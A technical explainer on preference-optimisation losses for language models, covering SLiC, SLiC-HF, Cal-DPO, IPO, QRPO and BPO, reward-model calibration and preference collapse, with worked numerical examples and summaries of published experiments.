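A vote of 60 to 40, or any other majority for A, leads to the same probabilities, since the loss still falls until d = m and rises after it. The probabilities of a model trained with the hinge loss therefore reflect which answer most annotators preferred, but not how large the majority was. DPO's logistic loss has a different minimum for each vote, with β times the implicit reward gap at 1.39 for 80 to 20 and 0.41 for 60 to 40.

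### What better ranking gains in use

Zhao and colleagues found that SLiC removed most of the beam-search problem. On the Reddit stories, going from 1 to 20 beam-search candidates cut the fine-tuned model's ROUGE-1 from 27.78 to 24.10. A SLiC model's score went from 30.00 to 30.02, with a peak of 30.31 at 10 candidates. They describe the improvement with more candidates as monotonic, but the small drop after 10 contradicts this. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, the SLiC model did improve at every step.

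SLiC largely removed the need for the workarounds developers had long used to get good output from beam search. One is length normalisation, which adjusts likelihoods for output length. Without it, the fine-tuned models scored 5.15% lower overall, while the SLiC models lost only about a tenth of a percentage point of their gain. Repeated phrases also became rarer on the Reddit stories, appearing in 0.90% of the fine-tuned model's summaries with length normalisation and 0.03% of the SLiC model's without it.

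The gains held for models from 50 million to 2 billion parameters, with no sign of shrinking as models grew. Their size varied a lot across the final tests on eight tasks. The 2-billion-parameter model's ROUGE-1 rose from 44.31 to 47.97 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, but only from 49.57 to 49.77 on a set of one-sentence BBC summaries. These models are small by today's standards. Every score in this group of experiments measures overlap with reference texts, so the scores can't show whether readers would have preferred the summaries.

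### SLiC-HF: human preferences in place of similarity

Zhao and colleagues addressed that in 2023 with SLiC-HF, short for SLiC with human feedback. The method keeps the rank loss and replaces the similarity score with human judgement. The loss is

L = max( 0, m − log π(y_w|x) + log π(y_l|x) ) − λ log π(y_ref|x)

The second term is the maximum-likelihood loss on a good response y_ref, with weight λ. It replaces the KL penalty in RLHF and doesn't require keeping a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model in memory. The team used a margin of 1 and tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, using about 64,000 human comparisons that OpenAI researchers had collected for earlier models.

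There are two ways to get the preference pairs. The direct variant trains on the human comparisons as they are, even though other models wrote the summaries being compared. The sample-and-rank variant first uses the comparisons to train a ranking model, which takes two summaries of a post and predicts which one people would prefer. The fine-tuned model then writes eight summaries of each post, and the ranking model picks the winner of each match in a knockout tournament among them. Each of the seven matches gives one preference pair.

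The main automatic measure was how often the ranking model preferred a summary to the human-written reference. The generating model had 770 million parameters.

| Training | Preferred to the reference | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 45.0% | 23.6 |
| Further fine-tuning on the best of eight summaries | 65.4% | 28.3 |
| SLiC-HF, direct | 82.9% | 41.0 |
| SLiC-HF, sample and rank | 86.2% | 38.0 |

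The ranking model had also supplied the training signal for the last row, so it was not an independent judge, and it agreed with held-out human choices only 73% of the time. The team therefore asked crowd workers to compare four summaries of each of 100 posts. The workers chose the SLiC-HF summary as the best for 73% of the posts, the human-written reference for 13%, and the summaries from supervised fine-tuning and its extended version for 5% each.

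Raters preferred SLiC-HF's summaries 66% of the time over those of a 6-billion-parameter model that OpenAI researchers had trained with PPO. SLiC-HF's summaries were a little longer, averaging 36.9 words against 33.0, and the two models' results were similar once the team controlled for length. When a reward model that scored each summary on its own replaced the ranking model, the preference rate for SLiC-HF fell to 56%, and its lead was not statistically significant. These results suggest that SLiC-HF matched PPO on this task with a much smaller model and about a quarter of the memory for model weights during training.

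The table doesn't show that the direct variant's summaries kept getting longer during training and never settled at a stable length, even though its loss fell as expected. The 82.9% comes from a checkpoint that the team picked with the ranking model's help. The team hypothesizes that the length kept growing because the human comparisons contain summaries unlike anything the model would write itself. The sample-and-rank variant, which trains on the model's own outputs, converged reliably.

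### The hinge loss since 2023

The name "SLiC" soon came to mean a different formula. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023) unified the SLiC and DPO losses, after complaining that SLiC lacked theoretical understanding. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes the change as dividing the policy's probabilities by those of the reference model, and then uses "the SLiC loss" for the new version:

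L = max( 0, m − β log[ π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] + β log[ π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] )

This is DPO with a hinge in place of the logistic curve. It compares implicit rewards, whereas the original compared likelihoods, so one loss can be zero on a pair where the other is not. Suppose again that the better response has a log-likelihood of −20 and the worse −18, and that their log-likelihoods under the reference model are −23 and −19. Training has raised the better response by 3 and the worse by 1, so the implicit rewards differ by 2. With β = 1 and m = 1, the new loss is zero and training on this pair stops. The original loss is still 3, because the worse response is still about 7.4 (e²) times as probable as the better one.

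The normalised hinge trains a model to make better outputs more likely, relative to worse ones, than they were under the reference model. A model can satisfy it completely and still rank its outputs badly by likelihood, so it isn't sequence-likelihood calibration in the sense used here.

Both formulas still appear in recent papers. *RainbowPO* (2024) gives the original, with raw likelihoods. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) does too, but its second term raises the likelihood of the chosen response rather than that of the separate target used in SLiC-HF. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the normalised version under the name SLiC-HF and runs it with the "hinge" option of TRL, a software library for preference training. Cal-SLiC, from the Cal-DPO paper, adds that paper's reward-scale term to a SLiC loss.

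Theoretical work mostly uses the normalised version. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, treat DPO and SLiC as cases of one general loss and study the effect of wrong preference labels. They prove that if the two kinds of example are well separated and there is enough data, the model orders nearly all new pairs correctly even when the share of wrong labels is not far below half. The proof assumes single-token responses and an idealised distribution of the model's internal representations. Ordering a pair correctly means giving the chosen response the higher implicit reward, so a model could do well by this measure without ranking responses by likelihood.

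Because the hinge loss is flat beyond the margin, a pair that clears the margin stops affecting training. Under DPO, every pair keeps contributing a gradient, which shrinks as the model separates the pair more. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) estimates how much each training pair helps on held-out preferences, and under the hinge loss any pair past the margin has a value of zero.

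How often this happens depends on β. Yao, Yuan and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model with a related hinge loss that has a separate margin for each response. At β = 0.1, most examples never reached the margin, and the loss behaved much like the smooth loss it was meant to replace. When β was 1 or more, so many examples passed the margin within a few steps that training stalled.

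Yao and colleagues also compared DPO with its hinge version on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a strong language model judges answers to everyday instructions. The hinge version won 34.60% of its comparisons and DPO won 34.41%. They count this among the cases where hinge losses do better, but the standard deviation was about 1.7 points, so the difference could easily be noise.

A larger comparison, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026), also found no clear difference. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and 19 variants, including a normalised hinge, and ran each five times. On school-level mathematics problems, no variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO, which drops the reference model, was significantly worse. Even ORPO's 4.1-point gain over DPO was not significant, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the hinge in either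 direction.

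## Reward-scale calibration: Cal-DPO and the size of the implicit reward

DPO and the normalised hinge loss depend only on the gap between two implicit rewards. Suppose that after training the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) is −3 for the chosen response and −12 for the rejected one, a gap of 9. The chosen response is now about 20 times less likely than before training, and the rejected one about 163,000 times less likely. Log-ratios of +6 and −3 have the same gap and so give the same loss, but the chosen response would then be about 400 times more likely than before training.

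The usual way of scoring DPO has the same limitation. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats DPO as a method for predicting preferences and counts a prediction as correct if training has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one, so the pair at −3 and −12 is a success.

### Why the chosen response loses probability

Xiao and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B with DPO on UltraFeedback, a set of 64,000 prompts with answers scored by GPT-4. The reward gap between chosen and rejected responses kept growing, but the implicit reward of the chosen ones fell below zero, so on average they had become less likely than before training. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) tracked a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that the chosen response's log-probability rose slowly at first and then declined, while the rejected response's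 fell throughout. Researchers call the drop in the chosen response's likelihood "likelihood displacement".

One explanation is that making a rejected response less likely is easier than making a chosen one more likely. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BPO*, point out that a model can do the first by boosting almost any other token, whereas the second requires boosting specific tokens in the right places. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) adds that the gap is measured in logarithms, so cutting a probability from 0.02 to 0.01 widens it by 0.69, but raising one from 0.50 to 0.51 widens it by only 0.02. When the rejected response is already unlikely, pushing it down further is the easiest way to reduce the loss.

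The probabilities of all responses sum to one, so any probability the two responses lose goes to others that no annotator compared. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) describe this as drift towards responses outside the training distribution and blame it for unstable training.

### Cal-DPO's definition and loss

Xiao and colleagues proposed to fix the size of each implicit reward as well as the gap. By their Definition 1, an implicit reward is "scale calibrated" with respect to the true reward r if

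log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = r(x, y) / β, for every prompt and response in the data

Cal-DPO trains towards this by adding two squared errors to the preference loss. Writing a for the log-ratio of the chosen response and b for that of the rejected one, the full loss is

L_Cal-DPO = −log σ( a − b ) + ( a − 1/(2β) )² + ( b + 1/(2β) )²

With β = 0.1 the targets are +5 and −5. For the pair at −3 and −12, the preference term is −log σ(9), or about 0.0001, so it has almost no further effect on training. The squared terms are (−3 − 5)² = 64 and (−12 + 5)² = 49. They push the chosen response up towards +5, and they also push the rejected one up, from −12 towards −5. (Cal-DPO's preference term leaves out the β that multiplies the gap in DPO. With it, the preference loss for this pair would be 0.34, against 0.69 before training.)

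Multiplying out the squares shows how the added terms work:

( a − 1/(2β) )² + ( b + 1/(2β) )² = a² + b² − (a − b)/β + a constant

The a − b term favours a wider gap and, unlike DPO's loss, never levels off. Only the a² + b² term depends on the absolute size of the log-ratios, and it penalises moving either response's likelihood away from its value under the reference model. The balance between the two terms depends on β. At β = 0.1, the loss pushes the chosen response in the example up with a strength of 16. At β = 0.001, where the targets are ±500, it pushes the chosen response up with a strength of 1,006 and the rejected one down with 976. These two pushes are nearly equal, and in DPO they are always equal, so little protection against falling likelihood remains.

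The Cal-DPO paper gives β = 0.001 as the experimental value in its proofs, but its implementation notes list a search over five values from 0.001 to 0.1. It also reports that a small β usually gave better results. At β = 0.001, the target of +500 is mostly out of reach because a response's probability cannot exceed one. For example, a 200-token response with an average token probability of 0.6 has a log-likelihood of about −102 under the reference model, so its log-ratio cannot exceed about 102. The loss therefore can't make the implicit reward match the target, and any benefit must come from the steady push on the gap and the mild penalty on movement.

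### Where the "ground-truth" reward comes from

Definition 1 requires a true reward for every response. Preference data don't contain one, so Xiao and colleagues set it to +1/2 for the chosen response and −1/2 for the rejected one, and report that this works well in practice. The "ground truth" is then the preference label written as a number, and it is the same whether the preference is narrow or overwhelming.

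In the earlier example, 80 annotators prefer answer A and 20 prefer B. With β = 1, each vote for A sets A's target reward at 0.5 and each vote for B sets it at −0.5, so the squared terms are smallest when A's reward is the average, 0.3. The same calculation gives −0.3 for B. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, this gap of 0.6 implies that 65% of annotators will choose A, but 80% did.

The term "scale calibration" comes from learning-to-rank, the branch of machine learning that orders search results and ads. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Yan and colleagues on the scale calibration of ranking models. An advertising system needs its scores to match click rates as well as to put the ads in the right order. Suppose one advertiser pays $2 per click on an ad with a 1% click rate, and another pays $1 per click on an ad with a 3% rate. The second ad is worth more per showing, at 3 cents against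 2. If the system overestimates both click rates by ten percentage points, their order stays the same, but the ads appear to be worth 22 cents and 13 cents, and the system shows the wrong one.

An advertising company can check the scale of its scores by counting clicks, so scale calibration in advertising is close to confidence calibration, with clicks in place of correct answers. Cal-DPO keeps the idea that scores need an absolute size but has no observable frequency to check them against. Xiao and colleagues describe their aim as "calibrating the learned implicit rewards", as distinct from confidence.

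### When the targets can all be met

The best policy under the RLHF objective, π*, does not satisfy Definition 1 in general, because its log-ratio is r(x, y)/β − log Z(x) and the definition leaves out log Z(x). It satisfies the definition only if Z(x) = 1, that is, if exp(r/β) averages 1 over the reference model's responses to the prompt. No policy can satisfy the definition for every response unless this condition holds, because its probabilities would not add up to one.

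The two-answer case, with reference probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, does not satisfy the condition. With β = 1, a reward of +1/2 for A requires a probability of 0.6 × e^0.5 = 0.989, and a reward of −1/2 for B requires 0.4 × e^(−0.5) = 0.243. These sum to 1.232, so no policy can meet both targets, and training results in a compromise between them.

The same failure occurs whenever the rewards average zero over the reference model's responses and are not all equal. The average of exp(r/β) is then more than 1, because a positive reward raises exp(r/β) above 1 by more than a negative reward of the same size lowers it. If half of the reference model's output had a reward of +1/2 and half −1/2, then at β = 0.1 the required probabilities would sum to about 74 instead of 1.

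The problem is hard to see when responses are long. Suppose the chosen response has a log-likelihood of −100 under the reference model and the rejected one −98. Meeting the targets at β = 0.1 moves them to −95 and −103. Both probabilities are still tiny, and the probabilities of other responses can offset the change with no detectable effect. Because Definition 1 covers only responses in the data, a policy can satisfy it on thousands of such pairs.

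However, training that makes one response more likely tends to make similar responses more likely too. A target of +5 requires a response to become 148 times as likely, so a group of similar responses that makes up more than 1/148 (about 0.7%) of the reference model's output can't reach it as a whole. If polite refusals make up a fifth of the output, they can become at most five times as likely overall, which is an average log-ratio of about 1.6.

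Matrenok and colleagues put the missing term back. Their method, QRPO, trains each log-ratio, multiplied by β, towards r − β log Z(x), which they label the "calibrated target". Estimating Z by sampling is hopeless at common settings. If rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β = 0.1, they calculate that a usable estimate would take about 10^40 samples, because rare, very high rewards dominate the average. They get round this by replacing each reward with its quantile, the share of the reference model's own responses that score no higher. Quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the original rewards were, so Z has an exact value:

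Z = β( e^(1/β) − 1 )

At β = 0.1 this is about 2,200, which gives the following targets.

| Response's quantile among the reference model's responses | Target log-ratio | Change in likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (best) | +2.3 | 10 times more likely |
| 0.90 | +1.3 | 3.7 times more likely |
| 0.77 | 0 | none |
| 0.50 | −2.7 | 15 times less likely |
| 0 (worst) | −7.7 | 2,200 times less likely |

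Under this objective, a response's likelihood rises only if the response is in roughly the top quarter. If the chosen response in a pair is only typical of what the reference model produces, the best policy makes it less likely, so its implicit reward should be negative. Cal-DPO would still set the target for that reward at +5, as it does for every chosen response. A falling likelihood is therefore not always a defect, but it is one when the chosen response is among the best the model could give, as a correct solution to a hard mathematics problem often is.

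### What the two theorems establish

Xiao and colleagues support the method with two theorems about an idealised version of the loss, which averages over all the responses the reference model might produce and uses the true reward of each.

Theorem 1 concerns only the preference term. Minimising this term leads to π*, the best policy under the RLHF objective, as does maximum-likelihood training that weights each response by exp(r/β). Weighted maximum likelihood pushes up the probability of every response, even a bad one, by at least a little. The gradient of the preference term instead raises a response's probability only if its reward gives it more weight than the current policy does, and lowers it otherwise.

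According to Theorem 2, the sum of the squared errors, multiplied by β and with β log Z subtracted, is an upper bound on the RLHF loss. Lowering the Cal-DPO loss would then also lower this bound. This matters because RLHF minimises KL(π ‖ π*), which favours a policy that concentrates on a few high-reward responses, whereas maximum likelihood minimises KL(π* ‖ π), which favours one that covers all of them. Xiao and colleagues conclude that, with enough data and a large enough model, Cal-DPO, DPO and RLHF all reach the same policy.

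That conclusion holds only if Z = 1. Otherwise, when the policy equals π*, each log-ratio differs from its target by log Z, so minimising the squared errors moves the policy away from π*. In the two-answer case with β = 1 and the Bradley–Terry rewards of 0.69 and −0.69, RLHF's best policy gives A a probability of 0.857, while the idealised Cal-DPO loss is lowest when that probability is about 0.83.

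The inequality in Theorem 2 also has a counterexample. Suppose that all responses have a reward of zero, so the best policy is the reference model itself, and that the trained policy puts half its probability on a response the reference model gives one time in a million. The other responses keep their relative proportions. KL(π ‖ π*) is then 6.2, while the idealised Cal-DPO loss, which should be at least as large, is 1.2. The gap in the proof is the step that replaces a sum over all responses with an average over the reference model's responses. The unusual response has a weight of one in a million in that average, so it adds very little to the loss, even though Cal-DPO is meant to prevent this drift towards unfamiliar responses.

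Linking the idealised loss to the practical one also requires assuming that the chosen and rejected responses are samples from the reference model and that β shrinks to zero. However, UltraFeedback's responses come from a wide variety of other models.

### The 2024 experiments

Xiao and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B on UltraFeedback with Cal-DPO and several other methods, then tested the resulting models on standard benchmarks. The table gives percentage scores on four of them: GSM8K (school-level mathematics), IFEval (following explicit formatting instructions), MATH (competition problems) and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects). Xiao and colleagues describe CPO as adding a term that raises the likelihood of the chosen response.

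| Training | GSM8K | IFEval | MATH | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after supervised fine-tuning | 28.13 | 3.21 | 2.04 | 27.64 |
| DPO | 21.76 | 10.49 | 1.36 | 26.73 |
| SLiC (normalised hinge) | 33.74 | 12.45 | 1.38 | 26.52 |
| CPO | 33.06 | 13.32 | 2.15 | 27.04 |
| Cal-DPO | 34.87 | 21.72 | 2.42 | 28.38 |

DPO made the model worse at school mathematics than it was before preference training, while Cal-DPO made it better. Xiao and colleagues suggest that DPO hurts performance by lowering the likelihood of chosen responses, which in mathematics are usually the correct ones. But SLiC, which has no reward-scale term and depends only on the gap, achieved most of the same improvement. It scored 1.1 points below Cal-DPO, a difference of 15 problems out of 1,319, which is within the sampling error for a test of that size. The evidence for reward-scale calibration is stronger on IFEval,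 where Cal-DPO led the next-best method by 8.4 points.

Xiao and colleagues also trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on human preferences. They used GPT-4 to compare each method's outputs with the responses that annotators had chosen. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred the method's output in 59.4% of comparisons for Cal-DPO, 57.6% for DPO and 58.9% for CPO. On Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, the figures were 64.6% for Cal-DPO, 59.4% for DPO and 63.4% for CPO. Cal-DPO's lead over CPO is about 0.5 points on the summaries and 1.2 points on the dialogues, and the paper reports no margins of error for either. The paper claims that Cal-DPO wins at least 60% of comparisons with the chosen responses, but its result on the summaries is slightly below that.

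Some of the difference from DPO was visible in the models' responses. Asked how to rob a casino, the DPO model rambled that it was only a computer program and couldn't help with personal problems, while the Cal-DPO model said in one sentence that it didn't know how. Xiao and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate the judge's preferences, so they don't show how often the DPO model rambled.

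Adding the reward-scale terms to two other losses, SLiC and IPO, improved both methods on the Anthropic dialogues. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one. In Cal-SLiC, the original loss and the added terms share a minimum, because the normalised hinge with a margin of 1 reaches zero exactly when both log-ratios hit their targets. In Cal-IPO they conflict, because IPO's own loss is lowest at a gap of 1/(2β), while the added targets are 1/β apart. At β = 0.1 those gaps are 5 and 10, and the combined loss is lowest at a gap of about 6.7. Cal-IPO still beat IPO, which suggests that the extra terms help for some reason other than reaching the prescribed scale.

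### Later comparisons and successors

Sun and colleagues accept the diagnosis but argue that the remedy, adding constraints to the loss, may bias training and hurt generalisation. Their method, BPO, replaces the gap in the DPO loss with the smaller of the chosen response's implicit reward and the negative of the rejected one's, each multiplied by β. For the pair at −3 and −12 with β = 0.1, these are −0.3 and 1.2. BPO uses −0.3, which gives a loss of 0.85, and the gradient acts only to raise the chosen response's reward. BPO has no numerical target for either reward. An optional factor, α, reduces the emphasis on the rejected response.

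They tested BPO against Cal-DPO on mathematics, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model wrote eight solutions to each training problem, and each preference pair consisted of the best and the worst, judged by the final answer. The average scores over five benchmarks were 41.0 for DPO, 43.6 for Cal-DPO, 44.4 for supervised fine-tuning and 46.7 for BPO. BPO's advantage depends on the loss, since in a separate comparison it scored 46.7 with a hinge loss and 44.5 with DPO's logistic loss.

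Cal-DPO's 2.6-point lead over DPO in that test comes entirely from one benchmark, AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics competition on which Cal-DPO solved six problems and DPO two. On the other four benchmarks, Cal-DPO averages 49.5 and DPO 49.6. Cal-DPO did better on three of them but scored 15 points lower on the fourth, Minerva Math, a set of science and mathematics problems.

Matrenok and colleagues did not test Cal-DPO, but their results bear on whether absolute targets help when the normalising term is correct. They trained 225 models with each method, and one of their tests was length-corrected AlpacaEval. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, QRPO won 50.6% of comparisons on one dataset and 49.8% on another, against 47.7% and 39.4% for DPO. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, QRPO won 44.4% against DPO's 42.1% on the first dataset, and the two tied at 38.8% on the second.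 On programming problems, where the reward is the share of tests a solution passes, QRPO passed 32.7% and DPO 30.2%. Part of the gain may come from the training data, because QRPO uses the reward model's scores while DPO uses only which response scored higher.

Li's comparison of DPO variants is the most controlled independent test of Cal-DPO. Cal-DPO averaged 52.2% on GSM8K and DPO averaged 49.8%, a difference with a p-value of 0.093 even before correction for the number of variants. This difference is also much smaller than the 13-point difference in the 2024 experiment, though the model, the data and the preference pairs all differ.

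Li lists Cal-DPO's training as pathological because its loss stayed between 10 and 45, but the formula suggests a more ordinary explanation. At β = 0.1, the value Li used for DPO, the loss starts at 25 + 25 + 0.69, or 50.7, because both log-ratios start at zero. A loss of 10 to 45 would mean only that the implicit rewards had moved part of the way towards ±5 by the end of training. Supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions did better than Cal-DPO both in Li's study, where it reached 54.4%, and in Sun and colleagues'.

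## Preference calibration: predicted win rates matched to human choices

Nobody can check Cal-DPO's target rewards against an observed frequency, but researchers can check the difference between two rewards, because the Bradley–Terry rule turns it into a forecast of people's choices. A reward function has preference calibration if these forecasts come true at the predicted rate:

P( a person chooses y₁ over y₂ | σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ) = p ) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

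Preference calibration is the same condition as confidence calibration, with "chosen" in place of "correct". Both apply to a pool of cases. Suppose a reward model gives the response it scores higher a 65% chance of being chosen in every pair. If people choose that response 80% of the time in half the pairs and 50% of the time in the other half, the model is perfectly calibrated over the pool, even though its forecast for each pair is off by 15 percentage points.

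*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard, under which the forecast that one response beats another must match the share of annotators who prefer it. The paper measures the average squared difference between the forecast and the annotators' share, which is 0.15², or 0.0225, in this example. The forecast is the share of reward functions in an ensemble that score the response higher, so if four out of five score A higher, the forecast for A is 80%.

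An ensemble of reward functions can represent disagreements that a single function cannot. Suppose two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A. A single reward function can't forecast all three majorities, because it would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A. An ensemble of three functions that rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB reproduces the shares exactly. Halpern and colleagues found that their trained ensembles had lower error than the best possible single reward function. But they count only the order of each function's scores, so a single function always forecasts 0% or 100%. Their comparison doesn't cover a single reward model that converts score gaps into probabilities with a sigmoid, which can forecast intermediate values such as 80%.

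### Testing reward models

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tests the pooled condition on choices that were not used to train the reward models. The team grouped pairs by the difference in reward and plotted how often crowdworkers had chosen the higher-scoring response. With perfect calibration, the points would fall on the sigmoid curve. Models trained only on helpfulness data followed the curve very closely, but those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident, meaning that people chose the higher-scoring response a little more often than predicted.

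The team wanted to use these scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. With a calibrated reward, a response that scores one point above another should win 73% of comparisons between them, but this holds only within the range of scores that the test covered. The models became less accurate when both responses scored highly. Reinforcement learning also pushed scores far beyond the tested range, where a higher reward no longer reliably meant that people would prefer the response.

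Recent tests mostly use benchmark labels. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, evaluated reward models on RewardBench2, where each prompt has four responses and one is labelled the best. They converted scores to probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials, so scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 give the first response a probability of 61%. Models with lower ECE tended to be more accurate, though the correlation was weakest on mathematics and on following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that confidence is a poorer guide in those tasks because a small error can ruin the whole answer.

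*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an ECE on RewardBench of 26.7% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 10.6% and 5.2% for two reward models of the same size. *WildReward* (2026) reports 2.76% on another benchmark after fitting the slope and intercept of a sigmoid on half of that benchmark's data. This result shows that a simple adjustment can calibrate the scores, but it is little evidence of how well calibrated they were before the adjustment.

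Benchmark labels record only which response is better, so they don't distinguish a narrow preference from a unanimous one. On mathematics, where the label usually reflects whether the answer is right, testing predicted win rates against these labels is close to testing a judge's confidence calibration. *CHARM* (2025) instead compares the win rates implied by a reward model's scores with those implied by language models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers. The reward model scored some models' responses too highly. A correction brought the two sets of win rates closer together, even for models not used to fit it. These win rates are averages over many prompts, though, so a reward model could match them and still misjudge individual pairs.

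### Preferred and correct

Preference calibration depends on accuracy only to the extent that people prefer accurate answers. In one test case from the 2022 paper, the prompt asks how US presidential elections work. In one response, the assistant says it doesn't know and suggests a web search. The other is a confident explanation that gives the number of electors as 270 and the number needed to win as 250, instead of 538 and 270. The researchers had labelled the admission of ignorance as better, but their reward models scored the explanation much higher. All three of the largest model's confident errors on that test set were of this kind. The researchers wrote the bad answer themselves and note that it probably differs from the model-generated text in the training data, so the example can't show how often such errors occur. It also doesn't show that the models mispredicted crowdworkers' choices,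 since crowdworkers might well have chosen the explanation too.

### What each loss aims at when votes divide

The training loss determines whether a policy's implicit reward gives calibrated forecasts. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer A to B, β is 0.1, and g is log(π/π_ref) for A minus log(π/π_ref) for B.

As in the two-answer example, DPO's loss is lowest when βg is ln 4, so g is 13.9.

IPO, short for identity preference optimization, is the method of Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Its loss is (βg − 1/2)² for a vote for A and (βg + 1/2)² for a vote for B. The average over the votes is

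0.8 (βg − 1/2)² + 0.2 (βg + 1/2)²

This is lowest at βg = 0.3, so g is 3.

Cal-DPO's squared terms are again minimized at the average targets. At β = 0.1 these are 3 for A and −3 for B, so g is 6. Including the preference term lowers g to 5.8.

| Votes for A and B | DPO | IPO | Cal-DPO's squared terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 40 | 4.1 | 1 | 2 |
| 80 and 20 | 13.9 | 3 | 6 |
| 99 and 1 | 46.0 | 4.9 | 9.8 |
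| A single vote, for A | no finite optimum | 5 | 10 |

These gaps are on a log scale, so when A gets 80 votes and B gets 20, DPO multiplies the odds of A against B by about a million, IPO by 20, and the squared terms by about 400.

IPO's gap implies a forecast of 57% if one reads it through the sigmoid, but IPO doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry rule. Its loss is the Brier score of a different forecast, 1/2 + βg, which is exactly 80% here. So DPO and IPO both train a forecast of the vote with a proper loss, and they differ in how they convert the forecast into a reward gap. (The match is exact for a prompt with two responses. With more, IPO's gap for a pair depends on how often each response beats all the others.)

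At Cal-DPO's optimum, the win rate predicted by the Bradley–Terry rule is still not 80%. The gap of 5.8 implies a win rate of 64% if β is included and 99.7% if it is left out, as it is in Cal-DPO's own preference term. Holding the reward to a fixed scale therefore works against preference calibration.

### One vote per pair

Preference datasets mostly record one choice per pair, so the last row of the table is the usual case. With a single vote for A, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between A and the other response grows.

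Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that if A beats B every time in the data, the best policy gives B a probability of zero at any value of β. A can win every time even when opinion is divided. If 80% of people prefer A, three randomly chosen annotators will all choose A 51% of the time.

This happens because DPO in effect rewards the log-odds of winning, which have no upper limit. Raising a response's win rate from 50% to 60% adds about as much reward as raising it from 99% to 99.3%. IPO rewards the win rate itself, which can't exceed 100%, so the penalty for moving away from the reference model always matters. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF suffers less from the problem because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks that protection. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback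 on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) cites a synthetic experiment in which DPO tended to overfit and IPO did not, but the setting was much simpler than a language model.

IPO's finite optimum limits how far the policy moves but doesn't improve the forecast. At a gap of 5, the forecast 1/2 + βg is 100%, the same as DPO's in the limit, because one vote can't show that 20% of people disagree.

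When each pair has only one vote, a model has to learn win rates from other, similar pairs. If it gives the same forecast for a hundred similar pairs, and the favoured kind of response wins 80 of them, the log loss is lowest at a forecast of 80%. This is presumably how the 2022 reward models became calibrated on binary labels. They were typically trained on the data only once, which left little opportunity to memorise individual choices. A model that fitted every label separately would forecast close to 100% for the chosen response in every pair.

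Conservative DPO deals with single votes by label smoothing. It assumes that each recorded choice is wrong with a small probability ε and minimises

−(1 − ε) log σ(βg) − ε log σ(−βg)

With smoothing, the optimal forecast for a single vote is 1 − ε. If ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the gap is ln 9 / 0.1, or about 22, instead of infinity. But smoothing biases the forecast when the data do contain the real shares. With 80 votes for A and 20 for B, it moves the forecast from 80% to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%.

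Whether smoothing is appropriate depends on why a label might be wrong. Im and Li model two causes. In one, annotators have a clear preference but some labels flip by mistake. In the other, the true preference is uncertain, and each label is a random draw that favours the better response. A developer would want to remove mistakes, but a preference-calibrated model should predict real disagreement. Im and Li cite estimates that more than 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, are noisy. How much of that noise is error and how much is disagreement can't be determined from a single vote per pair.

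### Preference collapse

Even a perfectly calibrated reward doesn't produce a policy that gives its answers in proportion to people's preferences. From the formula for the best policy under RLHF, the odds of A against B are

π*(A|x) / π*(B|x) = [ π_ref(A|x) / π_ref(B|x) ] × ( share preferring A / share preferring B )^(1/β)

Suppose the reference model favours A by 3 to 1, 80% of people prefer A (4 to 1) and β is 1. The policy's odds for A are then 3 × 4 = 12 to 1, so it gives A 92% of the probability the two responses share. This excess over the human share is called "preference collapse". Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, reserve the term for the extreme case, where the minority view practically disappears. Xiao, Hou and colleagues use the wider sense and argue that it carries over to multiple-choice questions.

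The policy can also choose A less often than people do. If the reference model gives B three times the probability of A, the policy's odds for A are 4 to 3, so A's share is 57% instead of 80%. At β = 1, the policy matches the human share only when the reference model gives both responses equal probability. Raising β to about 4.8 would produce a match in the first example, but would give A only 57% on a prompt where the reference probabilities are equal. A small β makes collapse far worse, as in the two-answer example, where B almost vanished at β = 0.1.

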